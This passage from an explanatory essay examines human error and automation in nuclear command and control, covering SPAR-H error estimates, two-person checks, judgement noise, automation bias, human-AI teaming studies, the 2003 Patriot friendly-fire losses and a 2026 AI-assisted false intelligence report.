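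There is little later evidence on whether behaviour changed. The GAO reported in 2017 that the Defense Department was making progress on the reviews' recommendations but needed better ways to monitor that progress and manage the risks. Completing a recommendation also doesn't guarantee that it achieves its purpose. In 2018 the Associated Press reported that the Air Force had disciplined 14 airmen from the guard force at F.E. Warren over a drug ring that used LSD. Some of their colleagues probably knew, as at Malmstrom. Ramie's interviews are more recent and deal more directly with missile officers, but she has no comparable interviews from before 2014, so her work can't show whether silence has become more or less common.

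Counting reported errors would not show whether the reforms worked, either. Amy Edmondson (1996) studied medication errors in hospital units and found that better-led teams had higher recorded error rates, apparently because nurses there felt able to report mistakes. If the reforms worked, a missile base's recorded errors should have risen at first. A commander whose promotion depends on a low count has a reason to discourage reporting.

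## Measure how often people err and how much they disagree

Two ways of measuring error do not depend on people reporting their own mistakes. Engineers use people's working conditions to estimate how often they will fail, and psychologists give several people the same case and measure how much their answers differ.

### Multiplying up an error rate

Human reliability analysis estimates the probability that a person will fail at a particular task. One of the simplest methods is SPAR-H, which Idaho National Laboratory developed for the American nuclear regulator, mainly with power-station control rooms in mind. In a step-by-step guide from the NRC, as the regulator is known, the analyst first decides whether the task involves diagnosis (working out what is happening) or only action. The starting error rate is 1 in 100 for diagnosis and 1 in 1,000 for action. The analyst then rates eight conditions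 and multiplies:

$$P = P_0 \times m_1 \times m_2 \times \dots \times m_8$$

A condition in its normal state has a multiplier of 1. These are some of the unfavourable ones for diagnosis:

| Condition | Rating | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness for duty | Degraded, for example by fatigue | 5 |
| Stress | High | 2 |
| Available time | Barely adequate | 10 |
| Complexity | High | 5 |
| Experience and training | Low | 10 |
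| Displays | Missing or misleading | 50 |

Suppose an officer has to judge whether a warning is real. Under normal conditions, her chance of error is 0.01. If she is tired enough to count as degraded, it rises to 0.01 × 5 = 0.05. A misleading display would raise it to 0.5. An engineer who trusted these numbers and could fix only one problem would therefore fix the display.

If the tired officer also has barely enough time and is under high stress, the combined multiplier is 100 and the error rate comes to 1, which means certain failure. Some tired, rushed people do get the answer right, so SPAR-H uses a different formula when three or more conditions are bad:

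$$P = \frac{P_0 M}{P_0(M-1)+1} = \frac{0.01\times 100}{0.01\times 99+1} \approx 0.50$$

where M is the combined multiplier. A newer method from the same regulator, IDHEAS-ECA, mostly adds the effects of bad conditions together. Put the same three multipliers into its formula and they combine to 1 + 4 + 9 + 1 = 15, for an error rate of 0.15. In practice the newer method has its own base rates and weights, but the example shows how much can depend on a choice of arithmetic. The regulator paid PNNL, a US government laboratory, to examine the technical basis for that choice by reviewing the literature and interviewing people who had developed such methods.

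### Why the figures are rough

For years, SPAR-H's documents gave no clear account of where its multipliers came from, so Boring and Blackman, two researchers at the Idaho laboratory, wrote *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*. They traced many of the numbers to an older guide for nuclear power stations, Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983). Where the handbook had nothing suitable, SPAR-H's developers had used expert judgement.

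SPAR-H's multiplier for degraded fitness is especially crude. It is 5 for both a bad cold and a night without sleep, and it is the same for diagnosis and action. Yet in the laboratory, sleep loss harms simple attention much more than performance on reasoning tests. SPAR-H's developers also recommend treating each result as the average of a very wide distribution, which runs from roughly 0.02% to 19% for an error rate of 5%.

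The best-known attempt to validate human reliability analysis (HRA) is the International HRA Empirical Study, run at the Halden reactor simulator in Norway. Fourteen crews of working operators dealt with simulated faults, including a leak in a steam generator. Teams of analysts using different methods, including SPAR-H, had predicted which steps would give the crews trouble. In the harder version of the leak, about half the crews took longer than the time allowed to isolate it. The analysts' estimates for a single task often differed by a factor of ten or more, and several methods underestimated the chance of failure on the hardest tasks. In an American follow-up, two or three teams applied each method. Even teams using the same method reached different results, largely because they disagreed about which conditions were bad for the crews.

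Fourteen crews are enough to identify a task that half of them fail, but not to confirm an error rate of 1%, because even if none of them failed, the true rate could be as high as 19%. The figure of 0.05 for a tired officer is therefore more useful for comparing two designs than for predicting how often she will be wrong.

### What a second person adds

If two tired officers each have a 5% chance of missing an error, and their lapses are independent, both will miss it 0.25% of the time. Swain and Guttmann's handbook provides formulas for lapses that are not independent, and SPAR-H uses them too. For high dependence, the chance that the second person fails after the first has failed is

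$$P(\text{second fails}\mid\text{first fails}) = \frac{1+P}{2} = \frac{1.05}{2} = 0.525$$

and the chance that both fail is 0.05 × 0.525, or about 2.6%. That is ten times the figure for independent checkers. The handbook has five levels:

| Dependence | Second fails if the first has | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.25% |
| Low | 9.8% | 0.49% |
| Moderate | 18.6% | 0.93% |
| High | 52.5% | 2.6% |
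| Complete | 100% | 5% |

Swain and Guttmann chose these formulas by judgement, to give a convenient spread between no dependence and complete dependence. An analyst picks the level by asking, for example, whether the same crew is involved, in the same place and at about the same time. Two officers in one capsule would meet all of these conditions, which suggests strong dependence, but "complete" is surely too pessimistic for two people who each have a checklist.

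Extra checkers add little when dependence is high. A third, equally dependent checker cuts the joint failure rate only from 2.6% to 1.4%. Five checkers cut it to 0.38%, which is still worse than two independent checkers achieve. The 2007 flight from Minot got past five sets of checks. If each had been independent with a 5% chance of failure, all five would have failed about one time in three million. Commanders would gain more from having somebody on another shift do one of the checks, without hearing what the first person expects to find.

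A rule requiring two people to check something may not produce two independent checks. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses at an Australian children's hospital give more than 5,000 doses of medicine, many of which required a check by a second nurse. In nearly all of these checks, one nurse told the other what to expect or they worked through the check together. The required double checks were not clearly associated with fewer errors, but the study was observational, so it can't prove that the second check was useless.

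### Can one tired officer do any harm?

A defender of the present system would say that calculations like these overlook the system's safeguards. An officer can't launch a missile alone, however tired she is. She needs a colleague, and both need codes that arrive with a genuine order. A launch also normally requires a command from a second capsule, and other crews in the squadron can block it. Even if two tired officers wrongly agreed to turn their keys, the locks, which fatigue doesn't affect, would still stop them.

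This is a good argument about unauthorised launches. But the locks don't stop an early-warning crew from misjudging what its screens show, or people from loading missiles onto the wrong aircraft. The remaining safeguards in those jobs are mostly other people, and how much they help depends on whether they make the same errors at the same time.

Shared schedules alone can make failures coincide. Suppose that one night in five is a bad night for everyone in the capsule. Each officer then misses 21% of errors, compared with 1% on a good night. Each still misses 5% on average, but together they miss

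$$0.2\times 0.21^2 + 0.8\times 0.01^2 \approx 0.9\%$$

That is more than three times the independent figure but only about a third of the 2.6% for high dependence, which requires the second officer to repeat about half of the first one's failures. Such repetition is more likely when a whole unit has learned to skip a check, as at Minot, or when a junior officer defers to a senior one. On these invented but reasonable numbers, shared habits threaten the two-person rule more than shared tiredness does.

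The effect of rest also depends on how independent the officers are. If each rested officer misses 1%, an independent pair will together miss 0.01%, and a highly dependent pair about 0.5%. Fatigue therefore multiplies the independent pair's miss rate by 25, though from a very low starting point, and the dependent pair's by five, the same as for a single officer. Adding a highly dependent second officer halves the error rate but does not reduce the proportional effect of fatigue.

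The two-person rule makes a false launch less likely, because both officers would have to be wrong, but it also makes a genuine order more likely to fail, because an error by either officer is enough to stop it. If each officer independently errs 5% of the time, the pair would fail to carry out a genuine order almost 10% of the time. That failure rate rises as the officers become more tired. Other capsules can take over, which is one reason for having so many.

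### When experts disagree about the same case

Error rates apply to tasks with a right answer that someone can eventually check. In warning work, officers often have to say how confident they are, and two competent people may give very different numbers. Judgement noise is the unwanted part of that variation. The main popular account is *Noise* (2021), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the lawyer Cass Sunstein. They separate noise from bias, which is an error that people share on average:

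$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

Suppose five officers study the same warning in an exercise designed so that the correct estimate is a 10% chance of attack.

| Officer | Rating | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | −5 | 25 |
| B | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| C | 20% | 10 | 100 |
| D | 30% | 20 | 400 |
| E | 60% | 50 | 2,500 |
| Average | 25% | 15 | 605 |

The bias is 15 points, which squares to 225. The ratings vary around their own average of 25% with a standard deviation of 19.5 points, which squares to 380. The mean squared error is the sum of the two, 605. Training that lowered every officer's rating by 15 points would leave more than half of that error. If the rules required an emergency conference at 25% or above, officers D and E would call one and the other three would not, so the country's response would depend on which officer was on duty.

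The formula counts an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size as equally bad, which is a drawback for this kind of work. Squaring also gives large errors a great deal of weight. Officer E accounts for more than four fifths of the total, so a commander might reasonably decide that officer E is the problem.

Noise has three components. Level noise arises because some people generally give higher ratings than others. Stable pattern noise arises when people differ over particular kinds of case, as when one officer is unusually worried by submarine launches. Occasion noise is variation within one person, who may rate the same case differently at noon and at four in the morning. In an American study cited by Kahneman and his co-authors, 208 federal judges set sentences for the same 16 hypothetical cases. The average sentence was seven years, and sentences for the same case varied with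 a standard deviation of 3.4 years. About half of this variance came from some judges being more severe in general, and the rest came from disagreement over particular cases, some of which may have been occasion noise.

### Running a noise audit

Chatham House recommends that organisations involved in nuclear decisions carry out noise audits. It suggests questions on which expert judgement may vary, such as when an officer would tell senior people about a problem in a command centre. An audit of early-warning officers could work like this:

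1. Experienced officers write about 20 realistic scenarios, each with the sensor readings and the political background.
2. Commanders say in advance how much disagreement they would expect and how much they could accept.
3. Each officer rates every scenario alone, on the same numerical scale.
4. Several weeks later, the officers rate a few of the scenarios again with the details disguised, some of them during a night shift.
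5. An analyst calculates the spread of ratings for each scenario and divides it into the three components.

Suppose the squared noise of 380 turned out to be typical, and consisted of 64 for level noise, 216 for stable pattern noise and 100 for occasion noise. A shared scale with worked examples might reduce level noise, and an agreed list of questions to ask about every warning might reduce stable pattern noise. Better sleep could affect only occasion noise, and even if it removed all of it, the mean squared error in the example would fall by about a sixth, from 605 to 505.

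The second step matters because leaders tend to underestimate disagreement. At an insurance company that Kahneman and his co-authors describe, executives expected two underwriters' prices for the same risk to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%.

In an audit, an analyst can measure how much people disagree without knowing the right answer, just as someone looking at the back of a target can see that the shots are scattered without seeing the bullseye. This is useful for missile warning, where there are no real attacks to test people against. Only measuring bias requires a right answer, and an exercise can supply one for artificial cases. No nuclear-armed state has published such an audit.

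Chatham House also proposes asking when it is appropriate to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. That question is poorly suited to an audit, since two leaders may answer differently because they have different values, and an organisation should not count that difference as error.

For questions that do have an answer, the book uses "decision hygiene" to mean routine steps that reduce noise, such as having people record their judgements before discussing them. Averaging two officers' independent ratings gives half the squared noise of a single rating, but the same bias. If the second officer hears the first one's number before giving her own, most of the benefit disappears, for the same reason that a prompted double check adds little.

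### Hungry judges and sleepy judges

The most famous claim about occasion noise concerns parole hearings in Israel. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight judges, who granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session, almost none by the end, and about 65% again after a break for food. Many people concluded that the judges' hunger or tiredness determined who went free.

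Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied the same year that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer, who seldom won, tended to come last in a session. Glöckner (2016) added that favourable rulings took longer. His simulations showed that judges who weren't hungry could produce much of the same pattern if they avoided starting a long case just before a break. These explanations may not account for the whole drop, but a hunger effect that large would be obvious to everyone in court, which is a reason to doubt that hunger was the cause.

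A similar dispute concerns sleep. Cho, Barnes and Guanara (2017) reported that American federal judges gave sentences about 5% longer on the Monday after the clocks went forward, when people had slept less. Spamann (2018) reanalysed their data and found that the result depended on how they had selected and transformed it. The effect was no longer reliable with methods he considered better, and in later years sentences on those Mondays were shorter on average.

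Neither study is a sound basis for predicting how a hungry or tired officer would judge a warning. The evidence that judges disagree is much stronger than the evidence that missing lunch or an hour of sleep changes their decisions. If warning officers are similar, a commander who only improves the duty roster will leave most of the noise in their judgments.

### President for a few minutes

The political scientist Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg's peace institute, built a virtual-reality simulation called The Nuclear Biscuit, after the nickname for the card with the president's codes. According to Princeton SGS, which hosted the project, they collected data from Princeton students and Washington policy professionals between September and December 2021. Participants play the president and are told that missiles appear to be on the way. They have a few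 minutes to decide whether to launch American land-based missiles before the attack destroys them. The simulation offers three ways to retaliate.

Two thirds of participants chose to launch, even when warned about uncertainty or a possible false alarm, according to Riles in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, the notes to a podcast interview with Weiner. In ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, a repost of a *Guardian* article from December 2021, Kütt said that most people had picked an escalatory option and very few had decided not to respond. "Very few" suggests a smaller share than the one third implied by Riles's figure, but Kütt was speaking while the work was still under way, and the two statements may cover different groups.

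If two thirds of participants launch and one third do not, two picked at random will disagree 44% of the time. Some of this disagreement is noise, and some reflects real differences over whether retaliation is ever right. In *Testing the Assumptions of Decision Making in a Nuclear Crisis*, Weiner (2024) says the results of one experiment and two controlled observations cast doubt on whether any president would decide as rationally as American policy assumes. The disagreement partly supports this, but launching is not irrational by itself. A participant who believed the warning could coherently justify launching as a way to destroy the enemy's remaining forces.

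The participants knew that nobody would die. That could make them more willing to launch, out of curiosity or because launching seemed expected. It could equally make them less willing, because they lacked the fear that might push a real president to retaliate. Students and policy staff also lack a president's briefings. Weiner and Kütt (2025), in *Nuclear Biscuit*, deposited transcripts of what participants did and of the interviews afterwards, with a release date of December 2025, so other researchers can examine the reasons people gave.

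The list of options people are given influences these choices and is easy to change. In a survey experiment by Weiner, described in Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*, more people declined to launch when the list included not launching. Some who would otherwise have chosen the strike with the fewest deaths chose no strike instead. They could have declined even when the list omitted that option, but they seem not to have thought of it.

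A longer list can also push people the other way. The psychologist Paul Slovic, the former Strategic Command nuclear strike adviser Daniel Post and three colleagues asked members of the public about a war with Iran. When people could choose between no strike, a nuclear strike that killed 100,000 civilians and one that killed two million, more of them chose the smaller strike than when it was the only one on offer, because the larger one made it look moderate. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) argues that such effects, familiar from consumer research, may also influence military and civilian leaders.

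Weiner wants advisers to present the option not to launch as prominently as the others. The change would take almost no effort, and she sees no harm in it. Every enemy already knows that a president can refuse to launch, so the change seems unlikely to weaken deterrence by making retaliation look less likely. The surveys give more reason to worry about an adviser accidentally leaving the option out, because the president's decision might then depend on who prepared the briefing.

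### Would less variation have removed the useful exceptions?

People often credit officers who trusted their own judgement, such as Petrov in the 1983 Soviet alarm, with preventing nuclear war. Six weeks after that alarm, during the NATO exercise Able Archer 83, some Soviet officials may have feared that it was cover for a real attack. A later American report said that Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, a US officer whose restraint helped keep the situation calm, "acted correctly out of instinct, not informed guidance". Unal and colleagues note that historians disagree about how dangerous Able Archer was, so Perroots may have averted less danger than this account suggests.

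If every officer had reacted identically, there would have been no room for an unusual one. Whether that would have been worse depends on what the typical officer would have done. Suppose that officers must report an attack whenever their confidence is above 60%, and that the warning is false:

| Average confidence | Correctly withhold the report, no noise | Correctly withhold it, noise of 20 points |
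|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% | 31% |
| 50% | 100% | 69% |

In both rows, noise creates a 31% chance that an officer departs from the typical judgement. That departure would avert disaster in the first row, where the typical officer is wrong, and cause it in the second, where the typical officer is right. Reducing variation is therefore dangerous if the shared judgement or the procedure is biased, so an organisation should look for bias before it makes everyone agree.

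We can't judge from the famous cases which row is more common, because people remember departures from procedure that ended well in a crisis, while most that went badly look like ordinary negligence. The crews at Minot were also using their own judgement when they decided a check was unnecessary.

Some of what Petrov did could be taught. If he had good reasons to doubt a report of only five missiles, every officer should learn to consider them, which would reduce noise while keeping his answer. But if he was guessing, another officer might have guessed differently, and it would be reckless to rely on the same luck again. Chatham House makes a similar point more cautiously, saying it is uncertain whether human judgement will be enough to prevent every future catastrophe.

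Commanders can also keep variation between officers where it is useful. It helps when several officers must independently believe a warning before it goes further, because one officer's odd reaction is unlikely to be repeated by the next. When a single officer decides, the outcome depends partly on who that officer happens to be. A sensible rule would standardise the questions each officer asks and let any officer record a doubt that goes up the chain with the sensor data.

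### How many tests are enough

Simulators and planted test signals can provide a direct measure of how often people miss something, but small tests are easy to over-interpret. If a crew gets through n independent trials without a miss, the highest miss rate still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Trials without a miss | True miss rate could be as high as |
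|---|---|
| 14 | 19% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A perfect score in 60 trials can't rule out a miss rate of nearly 5%, which is SPAR-H's figure for a tired officer making a diagnosis. One miss in 60 raises the highest rate the test can't rule out to 7.7%, and the test would then have to continue to 93 trials in total, without another miss, to bring it below 5%.

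Testing pairs is even harder. A highly dependent pair that fails together in 2.6% of trials would have about a one in five chance of completing 60 trials without a joint failure. If tired officers miss 5% of signals and rested ones miss 1%, a researcher would need about 280 trials in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

These figures assume that the trials are independent, but repeated trials with the same people are not. Sixty trials with one crew on one good night mostly measure that crew on that night. The trials should be spread over many officers and include the early morning, since trials run only at ten in the morning may miss the lapses the test is meant to find.

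Commanders could learn how well the force performs on average much sooner than they could learn which officers are likely to miss a signal. With one simulated warning per alert in each of 45 capsules, the Air Force would have 300 results in a week. An officer who stands eight alerts a month would need more than seven months to complete 60 trials and more than three years to complete 300.

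## Divide the work between person and machine

A computer can work through 3,000 simulated warnings in an afternoon and performs the same at four in the morning as at noon, so giving it part of the watch is an obvious remedy for officers' fatigue and inconsistency. But someone still has to notice when the computer is wrong and take over, which can be harder than the original job.

### What automation leaves to people

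The best-known account of this difficulty is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial control rooms. Bainbridge argued that designers automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, but they can automate only the parts they understand well enough to program. The operator has to do the rest, which in practice means watching the automatic system and taking control when it fails.

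People are bad at watching for rare events, as Mackworth's wartime research showed. An alarm can detect them instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Taking control from an automatic system is hard because skills fade without use, and a former expert who has spent years watching may perform like a beginner. She also needs to know what the process has been doing, which people who run it by hand learn as they go. And automatic systems tend to fail when something unusual has happened, so she will need more skill than usual when she takes over.

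Bainbridge also saw that if engineers use a computer because it decides faster or better than a person, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they look reasonable. This problem applies directly to AI. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

Satellite control rooms are a modern example. *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operations Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* (Heinrich, McAndrew and Pretty, 2021) explains that a satellite with a fault usually switches to a backup unit automatically. Its operators then have to confirm that the switch worked, find the cause of the fault and restore normal operation, often after spending whole shifts on routine checks.

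These drawbacks may still be worth accepting. Airliners became much safer over the decades in which their cockpits became more automated, although some crashes happened because pilots lost track of what the automation was doing. From Bainbridge's argument we can predict where trouble will appear, but not how much. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the argument to training and procedures, which also work only because people adapt them to situations nobody planned for.

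### How much to automate at each stage

Designers can automate each stage of a job to a different degree. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) describes four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. In missile warning, a satellite detects heat, software calculates the track, an officer judges whether it is an attack, and a message goes to the command posts.

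For the third stage they used a scale of ten levels:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
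| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Acts without any reference to the person |

The designer picks a provisional level of automation for each stage and asks how it would affect the person's workload, grasp of the situation, complacency and skill. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action would do. Parasuraman and his co-authors thought that reliable automation could be used at a high level in the first two stages, but they advised keeping the level low for decisions that carry serious risk.

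Later experiments support that boundary. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 of them and found that more automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but made people cope worse when the automation failed. This was most likely when the automation selected actions as well as analysing information.

The boundary between analysis and recommendation is hard to keep in missile warning. A display that reads "98% likely attack" belongs to the analysis stage because it recommends no action, but an officer with two minutes left would probably treat it as a recommendation.

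### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine instead of checking for oneself, either by following its output or by assuming that nothing is wrong when it gives no alert. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured both forms with 80 students in a simple flight simulation. Half had only their instruments. The others also had a computer aid that prompted them when something needed attention. The researchers told them that the instruments were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect.

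The aid gave no prompt for six real events. Students with the aid responded to only 59% of these events, while students without it responded to 97%. On six other occasions the aid gave wrong advice that the instruments contradicted, and students followed that advice about two thirds of the time.

The volunteers were students with nothing at stake, and the aid failed far more often than one in a control room should. But Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had already found both kinds of error among professional airline pilots in a simulator, so experience doesn't fully protect against them.

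Adding a second person does not appear to prevent automation bias. Skitka and colleagues (2000) compared students working alone with two-person crews and found that the crews were just as likely to miss events the aid did not flag and to follow its wrong advice. Two people who rely on the same aid share a source of error, so the aid can weaken the two-person rule even if both officers are alert. Training about automation bias reduced wrong actions but not missed events, plausibly because bad advice gives a trained person something to question.

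Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested a security decision on a much larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then saw a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI system and were allowed to change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most.

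The experiment compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI, so it can't show whether a short course would make officers more gullible. The participants were also members of the public identifying aircraft in a survey. Still, a commander shouldn't assume that officers who are comfortable with AI are the best people to check it.

### Complacency

Complacency means checking a machine less than its failure rate justifies, usually because it has worked well for a long time. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers do two tasks by hand while an automatic system monitored a set of gauges. For some volunteers the automation's reliability stayed constant, while for others it switched between high and low every ten minutes. The constant-reliability group noticed about a third of the automation's failures, and the other group noticed about four fifths. When watching the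 automation was the only task, people noticed nearly all the failures, so much of the problem came from having other work to do.

Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected that someone who rarely checks a reliable machine may be dividing her attention sensibly. If a gauge fails once a year and three other tasks need attention every minute, she will sometimes miss the failure even with the best possible strategy. To show complacency, an experimenter has to compare how often people check with how often they should. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) added that complacency and automation bias overlap, because both involve too little attention to other evidence.

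Deliberately varying a warning system's reliability would be absurd, but planted failures might have a similar effect. They would have to include cases where the software misses something, since a crew that checks only positive warnings will learn nothing about the events it fails to flag. Fatigue makes the problem worse because a tired officer has less attention to divide.

### Loss of skill

Skill loss shows up when the machine is switched off. In *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a drop of six percentage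 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 examinations, so they probably hadn't forgotten how within three months. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to mark the screen, a habit that a few weeks without the AI might correct.

The AI may also not be the cause. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, lower than their earlier rate without it. That difference could be due to chance, but randomised trials generally find that such AI raises detection, so the lower rate suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed. Doctors did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795, and may have been busier. The study had no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI.

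Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that their hand-flying skills were mostly intact after years of using automation. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. If the same is true of warning officers, their ability to follow a checklist would last longer than their ability to judge whether a warning makes sense.

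### When people with AI do better than either alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses appeared in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, showed a possible gain.

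The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Combining the two beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better.

A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose that a machine answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 80% correctly, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 26% of the questions. The machine will be right and the person wrong on 18% of all questions, and the reverse will be true on 8%.

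| How the person settles disagreements | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Always accepts the machine's answer | 90% |
| Tosses a coin | 85% |
| Always keeps her own answer | 80% |
| Always picks correctly | 98% |

To do better than the machine alone, she has to settle more than 69% of the disagreements correctly. If she is the one who is right 90% of the time, she needs the same success rate to improve on her own score, but she can avoid any loss by keeping her own answer, which people tend to do anyway.

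The experiments in this meta-analysis ended in mid-2023, so most of the AI systems in them are now obsolete. As AI improves, the person is the stronger partner on fewer tasks, so the unfavourable case becomes more common. Defense One (2026) describes research from the Wharton business school on "cognitive surrender", in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the answers and even relied on answers they knew were wrong.

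Newer studies suggest two arrangements that work better than showing a person the machine's answer and asking for a decision. Zöller and colleagues (2025) used a formula to combine diagnoses that doctors and five language models had made separately on 2,133 written cases. The mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models, partly because doctors often had the right answer when the models did not. The doctors had not seen the models' answers, so they couldn't copy their errors. However, the study used written cases, which are tidier than real patients and far tidier than a missile warning.

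In a Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women (Hernström et al., 2025), software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones. The radiologists found 29% more cancers than with the usual two readers for everyone, with 44% less reading work and hardly any more false alarms. A follow-up in 2026 found no increase in cancers diagnosed between screenings. The trial shows that a machine can usefully decide how much human attention a case gets while people still make every diagnosis. It didn't test the software alone, so it can't show that the radiologists improved on it.

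### The Patriot losses of 2003

The Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003 one killed both crew of a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, and on 2 April another killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. In a third incident an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar, but nobody was hurt.

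*Patriot System Performance* (2005), the official American review by the Defense Science Board, called the defence against Iraqi ballistic missiles a substantial success but found three shortcomings behind the friendly-fire incidents. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly, as it had in many exercises. The batteries were badly connected to other air-defence sensors, so crews had little idea of what else was in the sky. The Patriot also worked largely automatically, and its crews had been trained to trust the software.

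That style of operation suits a heavy missile attack, when nobody has time to examine each track. In Iraq, the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, more than 4,000 for every missile. The two losses amount to about one in 20,000 missions. The board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to make that possible.

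A British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the battery's crew had little information and about a minute to decide whether to fire. The software had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft gave no friendly reply to the battery's electronic challenge, and the crew couldn't see the wider air picture because the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived. Their training had covered generic threats but not how to recognise a false alarm.

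A person approved that launch, so the machine did not act alone. The case also differs from Skitka's experiment, where participants could see correct instruments. The officers in the 1979 and 1980 missile alarms could look at direct sensor readings, but the Patriot crew had a label on a screen and no independent way to check it. More scepticism might have led the crew to wait, but waiting could have killed them if the label had been right.

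### AI in nuclear command and control by late 2026

American early-warning systems have used automation for decades, and people still interpret the results. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes two efforts to add AI. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, has announced plans for a system that would combine data from satellites, radars and other sources to identify threats.

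Scharre and Depp, two analysts of military AI, told War on the Rocks in 2026 that nuclear uses of AI at the Pentagon were "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though some work continued, for example on the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems. Neither they nor Agahi describes an American system in which AI judges whether an attack is under way. Much of this work is secret in every country, so the public record does not reliably show how far it goes.

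In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call this a public agreement. Pranay Vaddi, then the White House's senior arms-control official, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that the same sentence appeared in both governments' accounts of the meeting, but that he "wouldn't call it an agreement". The statement includes no means of checking compliance.

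It is also narrower than the policy the United States adopted in 2022, which promised to keep "a human in the loop" at every step that matters for "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" seems to cover early warning, but a human in that loop could still depend entirely on what software has selected. Chris McGuire, another former official, argues on ChinaTalk that excluding AI from nuclear command and control altogether would be "profoundly wrong", because AI will greatly improve warning and detection. He would exclude it only from the decision to use nuclear weapons.

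The objection to McGuire's line is that the earlier stages shape the decision. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) asks what human control means if leaders rely on assessments produced by AI, or have so little time that they have to rely on them. It calls for every nuclear-armed state to hold independent reviews of where AI is entering its systems.

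### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report, later found to be false, that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN broke the story on 18 September in Lillis and Cohen (2026), *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

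According to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026), which closely followed CNN's article, a special-operations analyst used a chatbot that combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the ship's cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Four sources told CNN that the military had made plans to intercept the ship. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said that aircraft were already in the air. Officials found the error only when they looked more closely at the report just before the operation.

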